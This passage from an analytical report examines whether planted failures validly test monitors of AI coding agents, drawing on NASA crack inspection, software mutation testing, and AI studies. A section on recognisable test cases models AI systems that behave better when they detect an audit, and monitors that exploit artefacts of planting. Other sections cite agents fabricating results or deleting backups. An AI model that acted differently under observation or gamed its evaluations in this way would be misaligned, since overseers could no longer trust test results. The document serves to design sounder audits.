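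*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes shared mistakes with a model from reliability engineering, in which some failures have a common cause that affects every component. Suppose the company's monitor misses 10% of unsafe actions, and half of these misses have a cause shared by every monitor built on the same model. Adding a second such monitor reduces the share of unsafe actions that escape from 10% to 5.3%, and adding more cannot reduce it below 5%. A second monitor whose misses were independent of the first's would reduce it to 1%.

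Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence, because some cases are hard for any model. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. The company can measure the overlap by giving both monitors the same planted failures and counting how many both miss. To make a claim about the pair, the company should treat them as one detector and plant as many independent failures as it would for a single monitor.

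## Whether planted failures stand in for real ones

A pass on planted failures supports a claim about real ones only if the detector finds real failures at least as often, and no number of planted failures can establish that. Suppose the invented company's monitor finds 98% of the unsafe actions that engineers write into transcripts but only 70% of those the coding agent takes on its own. With 76 planted failures, the monitor will probably pass the test for a 90% target. With 7,600, it is almost certain to pass, and the company will have a very precise estimate of the detection rate for planted failures but still no estimate of the rate for real ones.

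The company can still calculate how much damage a gap could do. If the monitor finds a share s of real failures at least as often as the planted ones, and the company knows nothing about the rest, then

detection rate for real failures ≥ s × demonstrated lower bound

In the worst case, the monitor misses all the rest, as with types that nobody planted. But a failure can belong to a listed type and differ from the planted examples. For instance, the engineers might always plant the deletion of a backup as a separate command, while an agent might delete one halfway through a legitimate clean-up script.

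| Share of real failures that resemble the planted ones | Guaranteed rate after 29 hits out of 29 | After 299 out of 299 | After 2,995 out of 2,995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| 80% | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

A larger test helps a little, because a higher bound allows more of the real failures to differ from the planted ones. After 29 hits, the company can guarantee a 90% detection rate for real failures only if at least 99.8% of them resemble the planted ones. After 299 hits, 91% is enough. But the guaranteed rate can never exceed s, the share of real failures that resemble the planted ones, however many failures the company plants.

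The planted failures provide no information about s. To estimate it, the company needs a sample of real failures, but the monitor flagged most of the ones the company knows about. The ones it missed may look quite different.

### Cracks and bugs made for testing

NASA's standard flaw sizes, which designers assume a qualified inspector can find, are based partly on a 1973 Space Shuttle study of artificial cracks. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, traced the sizes to this study and found problems with both the cracks and the analysis.

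Two contractors grew the 420 cracks by repeatedly bending or pulling aluminium plates. Bending tended to leave a crack open, while pulling could leave it tightly closed, so cracks of the same size may not have been equally easy to find. The contractors then etched the plates with chemicals, which left many of the cracks visible to the naked eye on close inspection. Inspectors normally etch a part before a penetrant test, which uses a fluorescent liquid, but they don't have to before using X-rays or eddy currents. Etching improved the X-ray and eddy-current results too, so these methods may have worked better in the study than they do on ordinary parts.

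The 1973 analysis pooled cracks of very different sizes to get enough for a binomial test. One group for an eddy current inspector ranged from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep, and the inspector was credited with the smallest size in the group. When Parker and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray results with a modern detection curve, the standard flaw size rose from 70% of the plate's thickness to 83%. The 1973 sizes for the other methods were generally too small as well, except for penetrant testing, where a square root error had made the size larger.

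The reanalysis corrected the statistics but used the same inspections of the same etched cracks, so the 83% figure may still be too optimistic for parts that nobody has etched. NASA knows of no failure caused by the use of these sizes in almost 50 years, but this is weak evidence for the sizes because the spacecraft designs also have other protections.

*A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of flaw. A natural flaw arises from making or using a part. An induced flaw is real damage that testers cause on purpose, such as a crack grown by bending. A fabricated flaw is an imitation, such as a notch cut with a tool. In its newer guidance, NASA prefers induced cracks to notches, since there are rarely enough natural flaws of known size, and it wants a materials engineer to check that the induced cracks are representative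 of natural ones or harder to find. By these definitions, the invented company's planted failures are fabricated, because its engineers edit finished transcripts. They could induce failures instead, for example by giving the agent misleading instructions and keeping the runs in which it deletes a backup.

In software testing, whether planted bugs stand in for real ones affects the estimate of how many bugs remain. The estimate of 81 remaining bugs in the bug-planting exercise depends on the assumption that real bugs were as easy to find as planted ones. If the 219 real bugs the testers found were only half of the total, another 219 would remain.

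Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 357 real bugs from five open-source programs with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small artificial bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. But 27% of the real bugs had no counterpart among the mutants, including 17% that even new or stronger kinds of mutant would not have matched. Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger sets of tests catch more bugs of both kinds. When they compared sets of the same size, the correlation was weak, although the sets that caught the most mutants still did better on real bugs. Even the more favourable result shows only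 that mutants can help rank sets of tests, not that a set that catches 90% of mutants will catch 90% of real bugs.

### Planted and natural failures in AI systems

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of planted and natural errors in AI, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained small language models to notice mistakes in step-by-step solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. To make the training examples, they replaced a correct step with a wrong one, then added an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the next step admitted it. Some of these errors were planted, and others were natural errors by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

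| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

For each of 100 natural multiplication errors by Gemma 3, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors at the same step, and in 99 cases these included the exact natural error. Gemma 3 still recognised only a fifth of the natural errors. The researchers attribute the gap to context, since a model makes natural errors in particular situations and planted errors don't reproduce that pattern. So it isn't enough for a company to check that its planted failures include every failure the agent is known to have made.

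This test is harsh because the model looking for errors and the model making them had the same origin and could share blind spots. A monitor built on a different model might do better. The result is most worrying for a company that builds its monitor and agent on the same model.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested lightweight statistical monitors that learn the pattern of healthy agent runs and raise an alarm when a run departs from it. The main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the endless loops injected into live runs, depending on the agent and the setting. In 30 runs without injected failures, 11 failures occurred naturally. Three of these were fabricated results, and the monitors caught only one of the three. They also ranked the natural failures as no more suspicious than healthy runs.

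Those numbers are too small to estimate the detection rate precisely, since one out of three is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The natural runs also used a higher randomness setting, which led to false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Seven of the 11 natural failures were runs that stopped without an answer, a type of failure that Dubey had not injected. A trivial check for an empty final step caught all seven.

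Dubey also reports results for a set of fixed checks that recalculate the agent's totals from the data it received and confirm that it made every required call. The checks caught all 26 made-up figures in runs designed to provoke them, but only 4 of 8 in 120 later runs without provocation. If both kinds were equally easy to catch and the cases were independent, all four misses would fall among the eight unprovoked cases only about once in 700 times. Failures that testers provoke can therefore be unrepresentative of unprovoked ones, even when the agent really commits them.

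AI agents can also do better on real failures than on planted ones. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tested whether agents could find the causes of faults in databases. On 43 tasks with injected faults, GPT-5 named the right cause 43% of the time and GPT-5 mini 19%. On ten incidents taken from real users, the rates were 70% and 45%. However, the two sets differed in more than their origin. For the injected faults, the agents had to trace a wrong result back through several stages of processing. In the real incidents, the fault was always in the report's own query, and the user's complaint explained what the report should have shown.

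The three agents ranked in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4o mini last. A matching order would occur by chance one time in six, so this is only slight evidence that planted failures are useful for comparing detectors even when detection rates on them don't match those on real failures.

### Planting harder failures

One reply is that the company doesn't need realistic failures if it plants harder ones. If the monitor finds real failures at least as often as planted ones, a lower bound on the detection rate for planted failures also holds for real ones. Crack inspectors have long used fatigue cracks in their tests because they regard these as the worst case among surface flaws in metal.

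Planting harder failures is a good strategy, but the company has to know which failures are hard for its monitor to detect. Engineers can shorten or disguise an unsafe action, which makes it harder for a person to spot but not necessarily for the monitor. Ghafouri, for example, guessed wrong about which clinical errors would be difficult for judge models. Harder planted failures should increase s in the formula, but the company still doesn't know the value of s.

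Using harder cases also makes a good monitor more likely to fail the test. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of ordinary unsafe actions and 93% of hardened ones. Its chance of passing the 76-case test falls from 93% to 21% when the company switches to hardened cases. If the monitor fails, the company will be tempted to call the cases unreasonably hard, so it should decide before the test how hard to make them.

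### Cases that the detector can recognise

Planted failures are especially misleading if something gives them away as tests. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates how much this matters when an auditor tests an AI system that behaves better under observation. The auditor runs 400 cases and certifies the system if it fails in no more than 11 of them, which should demonstrate a failure rate below 5% at 97.5% confidence. The system recognises each audit case with probability d and fails in recognised cases at only 40% of its usual rate. If its usual failure rate is p, its failure rate in the audit is

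p × (1 − 0.6d)

A system that fails 6% of the time should not pass. If it never recognises the audit, it fails in 24 of the 400 cases on average and wrongly passes with probability 0.002. If it recognises half of the cases, its failure rate in the audit drops to 4.2% and its probability of passing rises to 0.087. If it recognises all of them, its failure rate drops to 2.4% and the probability rises to 0.743. Running more cases would make this worse. With 4,000 cases, the system that always recognises the audit would almost certainly pass, because its failure rate in the audit is below 5%.

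These numbers are calculated from an assumed 40%, and deVadoss didn't test any real AI system. But the same argument applies to a detector if we replace the system's failures with the detector's misses. Suppose the company's monitor misses 15% of real unsafe actions and, under the same assumption, misses recognised ones only 40% as often.

| Share of planted failures that the monitor recognises | Miss rate in the test | Chance of passing the 76-case test |
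|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.2% |
| Half | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| All | 6% | 32% |

This can happen even if the monitor has no notion of being tested, as long as it responds to some side effect of the planting. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that much of the reported performance of agent monitors comes from simple regularities in the data. Failed runs are longer, and the step labelled as decisive is usually the last one, so a rule that ignores the content of the run can score well. On failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step, rules based on such regularities performed near chance.

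The invented company could have a similar problem, because inserting a command makes a transcript one step longer and may leave the agent's later messages slightly out of place. It can check for this by scoring a rule that uses only transcript length. It can also make sham edits, as Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) did in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* when they trained a neural network to find cracks in a pipe weld. They had ultrasonic signals from only three cracks, so they implanted altered copies of these signals elsewhere in the scans to produce 20,000 images. They also copied crack-free sections to new places so that the network wouldn't learn to spot the copying, and so that they would notice if it did.

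The company could make a sham edit by inserting a harmless command, such as deleting a temporary file, where an engineer would put the unsafe one. If the monitor flags 2% of untouched transcripts and 20% of those with sham edits, some of its hits on planted failures are probably caused by the editing. Ghafouri's harmless edits to clinical records served the same purpose.

### What a test designer can do

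Planted failures are best hidden among real work. Under NASA's guidance, inspectors should not know which specimens contain flaws or where the flaws are. Each inspector gets the specimens in a different random order, and the labels don't reveal the flaws. But the inspectors still know they are taking a test, and Parker and colleagues warn that without time pressure they may look at each specimen for longer than they would at work.

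The company can also mix its planted transcripts into the monitor's ordinary queue. If it adds 76 over a month to its roughly 10,000 real transcripts, they make up less than 1% of the traffic. Mixing them in matters most if human reviewers are part of the detector, since reviewers can't make a special effort if they don't know when they're being tested. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases and remove each one before anybody shuts down the agent because of it.

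The sealed audit that deVadoss proposes is a good model for keeping that list trustworthy. Before the audit begins, the auditor chooses the cases at random from real traffic and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the choice but prevents the auditor from changing it later. The system can't recognise the audit cases because they are ordinary work. An independent party judges the outcomes afterwards. With this design, the system with a 6% failure rate passes with probability 0.002, however good it is at recognising tests.

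A blind planted test offers weaker protection than a sealed audit. It hides when the test is taking place, but each planted transcript still contains whatever traces the editing left. To get the full benefit of a sealed audit, the company would have to use real failures. If 1% of transcripts contain failures, it would have to read about 2,900 random transcripts to find 29.

If one engineer writes all the planted failures, the test measures how well the monitor finds that engineer's ideas. The company could instead ask two engineers, an outside security firm and a language model to write 29 failures each, without seeing one another's work, and report the detection rate for each writer. A rate of 97% for three writers and 75% for the fourth would show that the result depends heavily on who writes the failures. Similar rates would be encouraging, but four writers are a small sample, and all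 of them may leave out failures that are tedious to write or that they can't imagine.

The company should treat the method of planting the same way, because AuditBench's investigator succeeded more often with some training recipes than with others. It should keep at least one method out of development. If engineers improve the monitor using edited transcripts, they can test it on runs in which an agent was misled into deleting the backup. Wu and colleagues' models did well on the kind of error they were trained on, so a test that used only that kind would have missed their weakness on other kinds.

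Transcripts should also come from the agent that the company will use. When Dubey moved a monitor from one agent model to another with the same tasks, tools and types of injected failure, the monitor did no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy runs of the new agent raised its area under the ROC curve to 0.885.

The company can also check whether the monitor flagged the transcript of every real failure that turns up later. Customers may complain about missing files, for example, or an engineer may notice an unsafe action while fixing something else. The company must leave out failures that it learned about only from the monitor, because the monitor caught all of those. Even this sample is not representative, because people mostly notice obvious or costly failures.

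A small number of real failures can reveal a large gap between a monitor's detection rates on planted and real failures. Suppose the monitor finds 98% of planted failures and the company collects 20 independent real ones. If the monitor were equally good at finding real failures, the chance of it missing three or more would be below 1%. If it finds only 80% of them, that chance is about 79%. Twenty real failures can therefore show that the planted ones were too easy, although they are too few to demonstrate a 90% detection rate.

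Dubey's experience suggests that collecting even 20 real failures may take a while. A follow-up study needed at least 10 fabricated results to test the monitors, but 55 new runs produced only two, so Dubey made no claim about detection. A company whose AI rarely fails will have to plan for the same problem. It can keep the real failures it finds as a permanent test set, and write new planted failures that imitate the ones the monitor missed. Real failures that engineers use to improve the monitor, like planted ones, can no longer count towards the test.
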